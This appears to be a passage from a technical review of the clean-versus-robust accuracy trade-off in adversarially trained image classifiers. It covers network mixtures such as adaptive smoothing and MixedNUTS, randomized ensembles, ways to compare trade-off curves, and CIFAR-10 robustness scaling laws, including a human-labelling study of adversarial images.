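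Here i is a class and α is the mixing weight, between 0 and 1. The logarithm puts the output in the form that attack software takes as input, and it doesn't change which class scores highest.

Because probabilities can't exceed 1, an attacker with complete control over the standard network's output can shift the average towards a wrong class by at most 1 − α. The mixture therefore keeps the robust network's answer if the robust network gives it a probability at least (1 − α)/α higher than any other class on every input the attacker can produce. The required lead is 0.33 at α = 0.75 and 0.11 at α = 0.9. Below α = 0.5 it is more than 1, so no network can achieve it.

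The method also needs the robust network to be less confident when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with a standard ResNet-18 (95.28% clean accuracy, 0.00% under AutoAttack) and a robust one (83.53% and 40.75%). When the robust network classified an image correctly under twenty-step PGD, its top class led the runner-up by 0.768 on average. When it misclassified a clean image, the average lead was only 0.434. The standard network's average lead on clean images it classified correctly was 0.982. If every image had these average leads, and the right class were always the robust network's second choice when it erred, any weight on the robust network between about 0.57 and 0.69 would give the right answer both on attacked images that the robust network gets right and on clean images that it gets wrong. Real images vary around the averages, so the mixture still misclassifies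 some images of each kind.

The best-known result is on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The table also includes MixedNUTS, a later method that uses the same two components.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard component (ResNet-152) | 232.6M | 91.38% | 0.00% |
| Robust component (WideResNet-70-16) | 266.9M | 75.22% | 42.67% |
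| Adaptive smoothing | 567.4M | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| MixedNUTS | 499.5M | 83.08% | 41.80% |

Clean accuracy is lower than the standard component's by 16.2 points for the robust network, 6.2 for adaptive smoothing and 8.3 for MixedNUTS. The two components differ in architecture and training data, so the 16.2-point gap isn't purely due to robustness. The mixtures' results also depend on the quality of the robust component. In *AdaptiveSmoothing*, the notes to their code, Bai, Anderson and colleagues report 80.18% clean and 35.15% robust accuracy for a mixture using an older robust component, which scored 69.17% and 36.98% on its own.

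The 85.21% result relies on a third network that chooses α separately for each image. Bai and colleagues adapted it from a detector of adversarial images. It takes intermediate signals from both components as input, and training it leaves both components unchanged. An attacker can target this mixing network too, by pushing α down until the standard component determines the prediction. When Bai and colleagues added this attack to AutoAttack, accuracy on a CIFAR-10 mixture fell only from 42.78% to 42.66%.

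A mixture's robustness depends heavily on the attack used to train its mixing network. When the network trained against a PGD attack that had no access to the network's gradients, a CIFAR-100 mixture had 40.04% accuracy under that attack and 23.54% under AutoAttack. Training against AutoAttack's two versions of PGD raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 32.94%. A fixed mixing weight provides most of the robustness of a mixing network. On CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy set to 90%, a fixed weight gave 52.6% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, and the best mixing network gave 55.7%.

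### Moving along the curve without retraining

Changing α takes no training, so one pair of networks gives a whole trade-off curve. With the two ResNet-18s, accuracy under an attack on the mixture jumps from near zero to more than 30% when α is around 0.5, and clean accuracy then declines slowly as α rises further. In the version with a mixing network, adding a constant to that network's output shifts the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in the same way.

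Bai and colleagues compared a fixed-weight mixture with TRADES. They trained WideResNet-34-10 networks at TRADES weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 6, then mixed the networks trained at 0 and 6. The mixture's curve meets the TRADES curve at both ends, where the models are identical, and lies well above it in between. One setting of α gives 89.19% clean accuracy and 53.73% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, and another gives roughly 92.5% and 50%.

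*MixedNUTS* dispenses with the mixing network. In it, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) transform the robust network's logits z, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities:

$$M(z) = s\,|u|^p\,\mathrm{sgn}(u), \qquad u = \mathrm{GELU}(\mathrm{LN}(z) + c)$$

LN rescales the logits of each image to mean 0 and variance 1, and GELU is a smooth function that pushes low values towards zero. Raising the result to a power p above 1 then increases the top class's lead when the network is confident and reduces it when the network is not. The operator chooses what share of the robust network's robust accuracy to keep (98.5% in the CIFAR experiments). A search over 512 combinations of s, p and c then finds the settings and mixing weight that lose the least clean accuracy. The search takes under ten seconds on a laptop once someone has attacked 1,000 images and saved the results. On 1,000 CIFAR-10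 images, this method's curve lay above those of the fixed-weight mixture and TRADES.

The transformation can also weaken an attack by flattening the gradients it uses. The CIFAR-100 mixture had 42.97% accuracy under an attack that followed gradients only through the transformed logits, which is higher than the accuracy of its robust component alone. When the attack could also use the untransformed logits, the mixture's accuracy fell to 41.80%.

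For comparisons across sizes, the extra computation matters more. Both components process every image, so MixedNUTS on CIFAR-100 needs 107.6 billion FLOPs per image, against 77.6 billion for the robust network alone. Bai, Zhou and their colleagues trained a single TRADES network as large as their CIFAR-10 mixture, with the other settings unchanged, and it was no better than the smaller TRADES network. They attribute this to a training schedule that doesn't suit the larger size. Wu and colleagues met the same difficulty with a fixed robustness weight, so a single network of that size might still be able to match the mixture.

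More recent papers use other methods to draw curves at one model size. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) varies a regularisation weight and the number of attack steps when training Llama3-8B, so each point needs its own training run. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) draws curves for pretrained image models adapted to new datasets. On three of its five datasets, robustness peaks and then drops sharply as accuracy approaches its final 10% before convergence. This suggests that stopping fine-tuning early is another way to move along a curve.

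### Choosing a network at random

An operator can also mix two networks without running both. For each image, they use the robust network with probability q and the standard one otherwise. Clean accuracy is then exactly the weighted average of the two clean accuracies, and robust accuracy is at least the weighted average of the two robust accuracies:

$$R(q) \ge q\,R_{\text{rob}} + (1-q)\,R_{\text{std}}$$

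Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove this for any number of classifiers and any closed and bounded set of allowed changes. For a given image and a given change to it, the chance of an error is the sum of the probabilities of choosing the networks that answer wrongly, which is linear in q. The attacker picks the change that maximizes this chance, and the maximum of several linear functions is convex. Averaging over images keeps it convex. The error curve therefore never rises above the straight line between its ends, so the robust accuracy curve never falls below the line between its own ends.

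Robust accuracy lies exactly on the line if the attacker knows in advance which network will answer. Otherwise it can be higher, because one change may not fool both networks. From Dbouk and Shanbhag's formula for two classifiers, the gain over the line is the smaller of q and 1 − q, multiplied by the share of images on which the attacker can fool either network but not both with the same change. Dbouk and Shanbhag expect this share to be small, since changes that fool one network tend to fool others.

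An earlier paper, *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), argued that random mixtures are more robust than deterministic classifiers, and reported one that outperformed adversarial training. Dbouk and Shanbhag recount that two groups later broke that defence, and prove that a random mixture of two networks is more robust than both only if the share of images described above exceeds the difference between the networks' robust accuracies. A standard and a robust network usually differ by 40 points or more, so a mixture of them is unlikely to be more robust than the robust network alone, but the straight-line trade-off between them still holds.

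Every model size therefore has a concave trade-off curve, because a mixture of any two models of that size lies on or above the line between them. Mixtures can settle comparisons that single models leave open. For example, Wu and colleagues have two width-10 networks, at weights 6 and 18. A mixture that uses the second for 12% of images and the first for the rest has 84.58% clean accuracy and at least 54.45% robust accuracy, so it dominates the width-5 network, which neither width-10 network dominates alone. This puts the width-10 curve ahead, although the margin of 0.14 points is well within the noise.

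The straight line for random mixing applies only when an attacker gets a single attempt. If the attacker can submit the same altered image repeatedly, a network that answers only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of answering at least once in 20 tries, a weakness that robust accuracy doesn't measure.

### The narrow and wide networks on equal terms

Mądry and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks differed in robust accuracy as well as size (43.7% for the narrow one and 45.8% for the wide one, after PGD training), so their clean costs of 13.3 and 7.9 points bought different amounts of robustness. Random mixing corrects for this. The wide standard network has 3.5% robust accuracy, so to reach 43.7% the operator must use the wide robust network for a share

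$$q = \frac{43.7 - 3.5}{45.8 - 3.5} = 0.95$$

of images. The mixture's clean accuracy is 95.2 − 0.95 × 7.9 = 87.7%, a clean cost of 7.5 points. Its error ratio is 2.56, against 2.82 for the narrow network, so the ratio now falls by 9% instead of 6%. Per point of robust accuracy gained, the narrow network gives up 0.31 points of clean accuracy (13.3 / 42.9) and the wide one 0.19 (7.9 / 42.3).

The true trade-off line joins accuracies under the strongest possible attack, and PGD accuracies are upper limits on those. The comparison doesn't depend much on the standard networks' small PGD accuracies. If both were 0%, the smaller network would lose 0.30 points of standard accuracy per point of robust accuracy gained, and the wide network would lose 0.17. The wide network would still lose 7.5 points of standard accuracy to match the smaller network's robust accuracy.

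The comparison changes more for Xie and Yuille's ImageNet networks, where the 638-layer network is 4.5 points more robust than the 152-layer one. If the standard 638-layer network has 79.4% clean accuracy and no robustness, a mixture that matches the shallow network's 42.2% robust accuracy loses 11.0 points of clean accuracy, compared with 12.2 without mixing and 16.8 for the shallow network. The earlier estimate of about 7 points assumed that a change of recipe would trade robustness for clean accuracy at a much better rate. Random mixing gives a minimum reduction in the loss without that assumption.

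### Four measures of a curve

There are at least four ways to compare the trade-off curves of different model sizes. The figures below come from the straight lines between Mądry and colleagues' standard and PGD-trained networks.

| Measure | Definition | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cost at matched robust accuracy | Standard accuracy minus the best clean accuracy on the curve at 43.7% robust accuracy | 13.3 points | 7.5 points |
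| Robust accuracy at matched clean accuracy | Highest robust accuracy on the curve at 90% clean accuracy | 9.5% | 31.3% |
| Slope | Clean points lost per robust point gained | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Hypervolume | Area between the curve and a reference point, here 0% on both axes | 3,766 | 4,193 |

Comparing networks at the same clean accuracy favors sizes whose standard network is more accurate. At 90% clean accuracy, the narrow network gives up only 2.7 points for robustness, while the wide one gives up 5.2. If both give up 5 points instead, the narrow network reaches 16.9% robust accuracy and the wide one 30.3%, a smaller but still large difference.

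A trade-off curve has a single slope only if it is straight. On CIFAR-100, the curve through the four models in the table above is concave, so clean accuracy falls faster as robust accuracy rises. The loss is 0.16 clean points per robust point from the standard network to adaptive smoothing, 0.69 from there to MixedNUTS, and 9.0 per robust point over the last 0.87 points of robust accuracy. A study that reports one slope per model size has to give the robust accuracy at which it applies.

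Papers on training methods often score single models instead. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports the mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy, along with a score called NRR, which works out to their harmonic mean. In one comparison, a stronger training attack raised AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 50.91% but cut clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%, so the mean fell from 66.4 to 64.2. The mean weights clean and robust accuracy equally. On both of Mądry and colleagues' lines, each added robust point lowers clean accuracy by much less than one point, so ranking by the mean always puts the most robust model first, even for an operator who rarely faces an attack.

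Hypervolume is the area covered by the combinations of clean and robust accuracy that some model on the curve matches or beats, counting only combinations better than the reference point on both axes. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* ranks fine-tuning methods by a similar measure, the area under the trade-off curve. If one curve lies above another everywhere, its area contains the other's, so no common reference point can reverse their order. The reference point does change how much larger the area is. The wide network's area is 11% larger than the narrow one's when the reference is 0% on both axes, and 55% larger when the clean reference is 75%.

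### Curves that cross or don't overlap

When curves cross, the reference point can determine which network size comes out better. In an invented example, a small network has 90% clean and 0% robust accuracy after standard training, and 80% clean and 50% robust accuracy after adversarial training. A large network has 95% clean and 0% robust accuracy after standard training, and 76% clean and 50% robust accuracy after adversarial training. Each network's curve is a straight line between its two points.

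| Reference point (clean, robust) | Area, small network | Area, large network | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0% | 4,250 | 4,275 | Large |
| 10%, 10% | 2,960 | 2,944 | Small |
| 80%, 0% | 250 | 296 | Large |
| 75%, 30% | 140 | 96 | Small |

The reference points in the top two rows are both natural choices for CIFAR-10, because zero is the lowest possible accuracy and a classifier that gives every image the same label has 10% clean and 10% robust accuracy. Raising the robust reference removes the low-robustness part of the area, where the large network leads. Raising only the clean reference removes combinations whose clean accuracy the operator would consider too low, and the small network then loses more of its area than the large one does.

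The lines cross at 27.8% robust accuracy, so an operator should take the large network if they need less than that and the small one if they need more. Reporting the crossing point, with the clean accuracies on either side, is more useful than any total. The clean cost can rank the networks differently because it subtracts each curve from its own standard network. The large network loses 0.38 clean points per robust point and the small one 0.20, so the large network's clean cost is higher at every level of robustness, including those where it is more accurate.

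Two curves may also cover different ranges of robust accuracy. The narrow network of Mądry and colleagues peaks at 43.7%, so its loss of clean accuracy can't be compared with the wide network's at 45%. Extending its line past 43.7% would describe a model that nobody has trained. A comparison at matched robust accuracy should stop at the lower of the two peaks and report both. Random mixing removes the gap at the other end, since each curve reaches back to its standard network. Comparisons at matched clean accuracy have limits too. There is no narrow model above 92.7% clean accuracy. Below 87.3%, the wide PGD-trained network exceeds the required clean accuracy, so its robust accuracy of 45.8% is the figure to use.

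### The outer edge of a leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of more than 120 models. Plotting the leaderboard's entries by clean and robust accuracy and joining the undominated ones produces what looks like a trade-off curve. The MixedNUTS paper includes such a comparison, and four of its CIFAR-10 models illustrate the problem.

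| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Undominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 267.2M | 93.27% | 71.07% | Yes |
| MixedNUTS | 499.5M | 95.19% | 69.71% | Yes |
| Adaptive smoothing | 566.9M | 95.23% | 68.06% | Yes |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 266.8M | 92.23% | 66.58% | No |

The edge connects a model with 267 million parameters to one with 567 million, so moving along it changes both size and method. The bottom model is almost the same size as the top one but has lower clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, one WideResNet-70-16 scored 69.15% clean and 36.88% robust accuracy, and another scored 75.22% and 42.67%. Differences this large between networks with the same architecture come from the training data and recipe.

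The edge also includes models with trivial advantages. Adaptive smoothing stays on it because it correctly classifies four more clean images out of 10,000 than MixedNUTS does (0.04 points). A mixture that used the standard component (98.50% clean, 0.00% robust) for 1.2% of images and MixedNUTS for the rest would match adaptive smoothing's clean accuracy with at least 68.9% robust accuracy, and so dominate it.

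The RobustBench leaderboard alone also can't show how much clean accuracy is lost to robustness because, as Bunzel points out, it concentrates on robust models and supplies no standard baselines. The gap to standard accuracy is smaller for recent entries, but Bunzel still finds it substantial, especially on CIFAR-100. A trade-off curve for one model size needs a standard network and several robust ones that share an architecture and training data and differ only in the robustness weight or another setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness.

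## Two CIFAR-10 scaling laws fitted to training compute

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's performance from its size, training data or training compute. Two groups have fitted such laws for robustness on CIFAR-10, each using hundreds of runs against an attacker limited to ε = 8/255. One concluded that extra compute barely improves robustness. The other used its law to set a record for robust accuracy, which it predicted will stop rising near 90%.

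### A power law for the best robust accuracy

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets in four sizes, from 36 to 266 million parameters. They varied the loss (ordinary adversarial training or TRADES), the activation function, the number of attack steps (1 to 10) and the training length (100 or 400 epochs). Some runs added a million images from a generative model to the original 50,000. Training compute varied about a hundredfold across the runs.

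They divided this range into 19 equal bins, kept the run with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\alpha}, \qquad C = 50.86,\quad \alpha = 0.01$$

Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, so 60% becomes 61.4%. Any exponent between 0.005 and 0.015 rounds to 0.01, so the gain could be between 0.7 and 2.1 points. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that scaling compute is neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve robustness.

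### A loss formula with separate terms for model and data

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, scaled the network and the dataset together. They report 238 training runs. For the fits, they trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and each network saw nearly every image only once. All runs used TRADES with a robustness weight of 5 and a ten-step attack. The images came from seven generator settings that differed in quality, as measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better).

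Their simplest method follows the lower edge, or envelope, of the training curves. For a given generator, they plotted every run's test loss against its training compute and took the lowest loss at each of 1,000 compute levels. They dropped any level where a run with less compute had a lower loss, and recorded the network size N and number of images D of the best run at each remaining level. With images from one of the best generators, the best network size grew as FLOPs^0.56 and the best number of images as FLOPs^0.43. With ten times the compute, the network should therefore be about 3.6 times as large and trained on 2.7 times as many images. With the worst images the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, because extra compute lowers the loss more when used for a larger network than for more poor-quality images.

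The envelope can't predict what happens beyond the largest runs, so they also fitted a formula for the loss. With synthetic images of perfect quality it is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{D^{q}} + E$$

with A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, p = 0.24 and q = 0.23. Only a larger network shrinks the first term, only more images shrink the second, and nothing shrinks E. Two further parameters adjust B and E for imperfect images.

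Training compute in these runs is very close to 7,822 × N × D. The N and D that minimise the loss for a given amount of compute grow as FLOPs^(q/(p+q)) and FLOPs^(p/(p+q)) respectively. Bartoldson and colleagues report exponents of 0.48 and 0.52, so network and data should grow at about the same rate. The loss terms that depend on N and D then both fall as FLOPs^(−pq/(p+q)), or FLOPs^(−0.117), so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 24% of the loss above E.

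They converted loss L to accuracy with a fitted straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. With unlimited compute and perfect synthetic images, the predicted loss levels off at E = 0.48, which corresponds to 89.8% accuracy. With one of their best real generators, E rises to 0.56 and accuracy falls to 84%. A third formula, which models image quality differently, gives E = 0.52 with perfect images, or 87% accuracy.

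The laws were also useful for choosing model and dataset sizes. The previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, had 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and was too large for its training data according to all three methods. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute on more images, reached 71.59%. The largest run, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images (300 million of them distinct), reached 73.71%. For this run, the formula predicts 73.7% under a 40-step PGD attack, which usually leaves accuracy about a point higher than AutoAttack does. The prediction was therefore about a point too low.

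### Why the verdicts differ

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Debenedetti and colleagues never had more than about a million distinct images, so their extra compute went into larger networks, more attack steps or more passes over the same images. In Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, a fixed dataset limits accuracy however large the network is. With images from their best generator, the limit would be about 67% for 5 million images and about 75% for 100 million.

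Debenedetti and colleagues used the most compute when they trained a WideResNet-70-16 for 400 epochs and reached 59.92%. If an epoch there means 50,000 images, the network saw 20 million images, most of them repeats. The formula predicts about 67% for the same network trained on 20 million distinct images, which takes about the same compute. Even after subtracting a point for AutoAttack, the distinct images would add around 6 points. Under Debenedetti and colleagues' own law, that gain would take more than four tenfold increases in compute.

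Debenedetti and colleagues also found, on a smaller scale, that runs with synthetic data improved faster with compute than runs without it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* isolates the effect using networks with a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the input. Its experiments used subsets of CIFAR-10 and kept compute constant by training for proportionally more epochs on smaller subsets. Doubling the number of distinct images added about 5 points of guaranteed robust accuracy. Extra compute on the same images helped much less, and its benefit flattened out.

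Bartoldson and colleagues also used more compute. The largest runs of Debenedetti and colleagues used about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs by the 7,822 × N × D rule, and the 73.71% network used about 1.4 × 10^21, or 34 times as much. The power law predicts that 34 times the compute would raise the best accuracy of Debenedetti and colleagues from 60.14% to 62.3%, more than 11 points below what the larger run achieved. The law describes how accuracy changes with compute when the data stays fixed, and its prediction was too low once the data grew too.

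The shape of the formula matters less. With an exponent as small as 0.01, a power law is nearly a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so every tenfold increase adds about 1.4 points and the formula can predict accuracy above 100%. In the other formula, each tenfold increase adds 24% less than the one before. Starting from 10^21 FLOPs with perfect images, the first three gains are 2.8, 2.2 and 1.7 points. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching humans would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. Both groups therefore think that scale alone won't solve the problem.

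A further weakness of the power law is that one of the 320 runs fell short of the published result it tried to reproduce. It copied a recipe by Gowal and colleagues that had reached 63.58% under AutoAttack, but got only the 59.92% mentioned above. Debenedetti and colleagues rechecked their code and settings without finding the cause, and suggested that the method is sensitive to small changes in training. Their law predicts a gain of only 2.7 points across the whole range they tested, so closing the 3.66-point gap would take nearly 400 times the compute. The exponent would be unchanged if every run fell short by a similar proportion, but the true curve is steeper than the fitted one if the expensive runs fell short by more. They give no confidence intervals, so it isn't possible to tell which from their data.

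### Exponents for accuracy and for error

Debenedetti and colleagues write that standard training has much higher growth rates, but they didn't fit a law to standard networks. They took the form of their law from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), which analysed results from 1,058 papers. It reports that compute grows as the ninth power of performance on ImageNet. Performance therefore grows as compute to the power of 1/9, or about 0.11, which seems to make standard training eleven times as responsive to compute as adversarial training.

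But "performance" in that fit means the classification error rate, so the slope of −0.11 describes how fast error falls, while the 0.01 of Debenedetti and colleagues describes how fast accuracy rises. The table shows both trends as error and as accuracy, starting from the 11.5% error that Thompson and colleagues list as the best at the time.

| Trend | Accuracy before | Accuracy after ten times the compute | Exponent for accuracy | Exponent for error |
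|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ImageNet (Thompson and colleagues) | 88.5% | 91.1% | 0.012 | −0.11 |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 (Debenedetti and colleagues) | 60.0% | 61.4% | 0.010 | −0.015 |

The two trends are almost the same when measured by accuracy, but standard training improves about seven times as fast when measured by error. For small changes, the accuracy exponent is the absolute value of the error exponent times the ratio of error to accuracy. A classifier with 11.5% error therefore has a small accuracy exponent even if its error is falling quickly.

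The error scale is better for judging whether adversarial training responds less to compute, since the networks start from such different accuracies. If standard training followed the same error trend from 60%, ten times the compute would take it to 69%. Debenedetti and colleagues are therefore probably right about the direction of the difference, but this comparison can't establish its size. It compares ImageNet with CIFAR-10, for which Thompson and colleagues found too few papers that reported compute. Their slope of −0.11 is also based on the operations in one pass through the network, not the whole training run. When they estimated training compute from the hardware and time that each paper reported, the power rose from 9 to about 14, which is a slope of only −0.07. They also estimated the best performance at each level of compute, as Debenedetti and colleagues do, and got a power of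 11.

### What the laws leave out

Neither law measures how much clean accuracy a network loses by being made robust. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted only robust accuracy, so two networks with the same AutoAttack accuracy count as equal even if one misclassifies twice as many unaltered images.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the TRADES loss, which is the clean loss plus 5 times the stability penalty. The total alone doesn't show how large each part is. For example, a clean loss of 0.25 with a penalty of 0.09 and a clean loss of 0.40 with a penalty of 0.06 both give 0.70. The linear fit from loss to accuracy predicts only accuracy under attack.

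The weight was also fixed at 5 for every size. Wu and colleagues found that wider networks reach their best robust accuracy at higher weights, so a fixed weight may understate what large networks can do. It could also shift the recommended split of compute between network and data, because that split minimises this loss.

Bartoldson and colleagues report the clean accuracy of their best networks, which was 93.11% with 79 million parameters and 93.68% with 366 million. They trained no standard networks on the same images for comparison. Synthetic data seems to raise clean accuracy as well as robustness. A network they trained only on synthetic images reached 93.27%, while a WideResNet-70-16 in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, trained without extra data under a different recipe, reached 85.51%.

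### Matching on compute

Adding the clean cost to these laws would require choosing a standard network for comparison. Most of the costs in earlier sections come from comparing networks of the same size. Bartoldson and colleagues count the extra compute the robust network gets in such a comparison in forward passes (runs of the network on one image).

| Step in training | Cost in forward passes |
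|---|---|
| Standard training: one forward pass, one backward pass to update the weights | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Ten attack steps, each a forward pass and a backward pass for the image only | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Clean output for the attack to compare against | 1 |
| TRADES loss: two forward passes and a backward pass on both versions of the image | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Adversarial training in total | 27 |

An adversarial training step therefore costs nine times as much as a standard one. With the same compute, the standard network could be nine times as large, or train nine times as long, or some mixture of the two. Write e(F) for the error of a standard network trained with compute F, and k for the extra cost of adversarial training. The clean cost at matched compute is then

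$$C_{\text{compute}} = C_{\text{size}} + \left[e(F) - e(kF)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the improvement a standard network would get from k times the compute. If standard accuracy has stopped rising, the term is close to zero and the two ways of matching give nearly the same result. Standard accuracy had nearly stopped rising in Xie and Yuille's ImageNet networks, where more than doubling the depth added only 0.5 points. If further compute adds nothing, the 152-layer network's clean cost rises from 16.8 points to about 17.3.

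Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks were still improving. Their seven-step training takes about 5.7 times as much compute as standard training by the same count. The wide standard network needs about 100 times the compute of the narrow one and is 2.5 points more accurate. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute between them, 5.7 times the compute would add about 0.9 points to the narrow standard network's accuracy. The experiment included no standard network larger than the wide one, so the table shows two possibilities.

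| Standard network for comparison | Clean cost, narrow (points) | Clean cost, wide (points) | Error ratio, narrow | Error ratio, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 13.3 | 7.9 | 2.82 | 2.65 |
| Same compute, only the narrow one gains 0.9 points | 14.2 | 7.9 | 3.22 | 2.65 |
| Same compute, both gain 0.9 points | 14.2 | 8.8 | 3.22 | 3.26 |

The loss in clean accuracy from robustness, in percentage points, shrinks with width in every row. The error ratio falls clearly if the wide standard network cannot improve further, and rises slightly if it improves as much as the narrow one. So the small fall in the ratio at equal size persists after matching on compute only if standard accuracy levels off at the larger size.

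If standard error follows a power law in compute with an exponent of −0.11, matching on compute can't change the trend in the error ratio. Nine times the compute lowers standard error by 21% at every size, so every error ratio rises by the same factor, 1.27. The gap in percentage points grows by 21% of the original standard error, so it grows most for the small networks, which make the most errors.

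A larger standard network takes more compute to run on every image, so an operator with limited compute for running the network should compare networks of equal size, while a laboratory with limited training compute should compare networks trained with equal compute. The choice matters less when adversarial training is a short stage after a long standard one, as with the language models in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), where the defence needed about 0.3% of pretraining compute at the smallest size and 0.03% at the largest.

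### Matching on parameters

Equal compute doesn't determine a network's size either. According to Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, a network half the best size can reach the same loss with only about 10% more compute if it is trained on more images. Networks with the same number of parameters can also differ in robustness, because their designs can be very different.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* tested this using TRADES with a weight of 6 and no extra data. It compared five designs for a residual network's repeated block of layers, at about 265 million parameters and 39 billion FLOPs per image. The usual WideResNet block reached 85.51% clean accuracy and 56.78% under twenty-step PGD. The best design narrows the signal before the main convolution, splits that convolution into several smaller ones and rescales the channels afterwards. At equal size and compute,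 it reached 86.55% clean accuracy and 60.48% under PGD.

Robust accuracy also depends on the balance between depth, measured as the number of blocks, and width, measured as the sum of the widening factors of the network's three stages. When the experiments increased depth's share of the combined total at constant FLOPs, robust accuracy rose until that share reached about 70%, then fell quickly. The paper's RobustResNets combine this ratio with the best block. The table compares the smallest and largest of them with WideResNets that use nearly the same FLOPs, with results averaged over three training runs.

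| Network | Parameters | FLOPs per image | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5M | 5.2 billion | 84.62% | 51.66% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2M | 5.1 billion | 85.46% | 54.42% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267M | 38.8 billion | 85.51% | 52.80% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147M | 39.4 billion | 87.10% | 56.29% |

The WideResNet gains 1.1 points of robust accuracy and 0.9 of clean accuracy from seven times the parameters. The RobustResNets gain 1.9 and 1.6 points from the smaller to the larger, and the smallest is more robust than the largest WideResNet with a fourteenth of the parameters. The slope of robustness against size can therefore depend on which family of networks a study uses. The paper doesn't report standard training for these networks, so we can't tell whether the better designs lose less clean accuracy to adversarial training or are just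 better classifiers.

The choice between parameters and FLOPs affects the size of the advantage. A RobustResNet with 39.0 million parameters is 3.8 points more robust than the WideResNet with 36.5 million, but it needs twice the FLOPs. At equal FLOPs the advantage is 2.8 points. (FLOP counts themselves need care across papers. Debenedetti and colleagues give 77.6 billion for the WideResNet-70-16, exactly twice the figure above, probably because they count a multiplication and the addition after it as two operations.)

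The 79-million-parameter network that beat the old record with the same compute may have done so partly because its shape is closer to the best ratio. It is a WideResNet-82-8, in which depth makes up about 62% of the total on the measure above, compared with 41% for the old record holder. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra training images, but their formula can't separate the two effects because it describes a network only by its number of parameters.

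### Images that no longer match their labels

A plateau at 90% could mean that the formula is wrong or that the test can't be passed. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of the research group and the language model GPT-4 label the 2,629 altered test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Each rated their confidence in every label as high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

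The people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly on average, roughly 25% less than on the unaltered versions. If we assume they would also get right all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose its label, or if one did so with high confidence. They classed the other 727 images as invalid. Some of these showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had made the image look like another class, so the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

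The agreement between 90.46% and the predicted 89.8% is weak evidence for the prediction, because the other loss formula predicts 87% and the human figure comes from only three raters at one laboratory. The attack also explains only part of the ceiling. People misclassified some of the unaltered images too, and from the figures above, those mistakes account for 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points that people lose. On the other hand, the 90.46% may be too high, because the assumption about the 7,371 easy images favours people and the attack targeted a network rather than people. The study gives good evidence that some adversarial images on this benchmark are unfair, but only a rough estimate of how many.

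A ceiling below 100% changes every relative measure of robustness. The 79-million-parameter network has 71.59% robust accuracy, and the 366-million-parameter network has 73.71%.

| Robust error of the two networks | 79M parameters | 366M parameters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured from 100% | 28.4 points | 26.3 points | 7.5% |
| Measured from 90.46% | 18.9 points | 16.8 points | 11.2% |

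Counting only the error above the plateau leaves the improvement in points unchanged, but makes it a larger share of the error and the exponent steeper. In the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, increasing compute tenfold from 10^21 FLOPs with perfect images lowers total robust error from 22.2% to 19.4%, an exponent of −0.06. For the error above the plateau, the exponent is −0.117, close to the −0.11 that Thompson and colleagues found for standard error on ImageNet. Some of the apparent slowness of adversarial training may therefore come from including errors that no amount of compute can remove.

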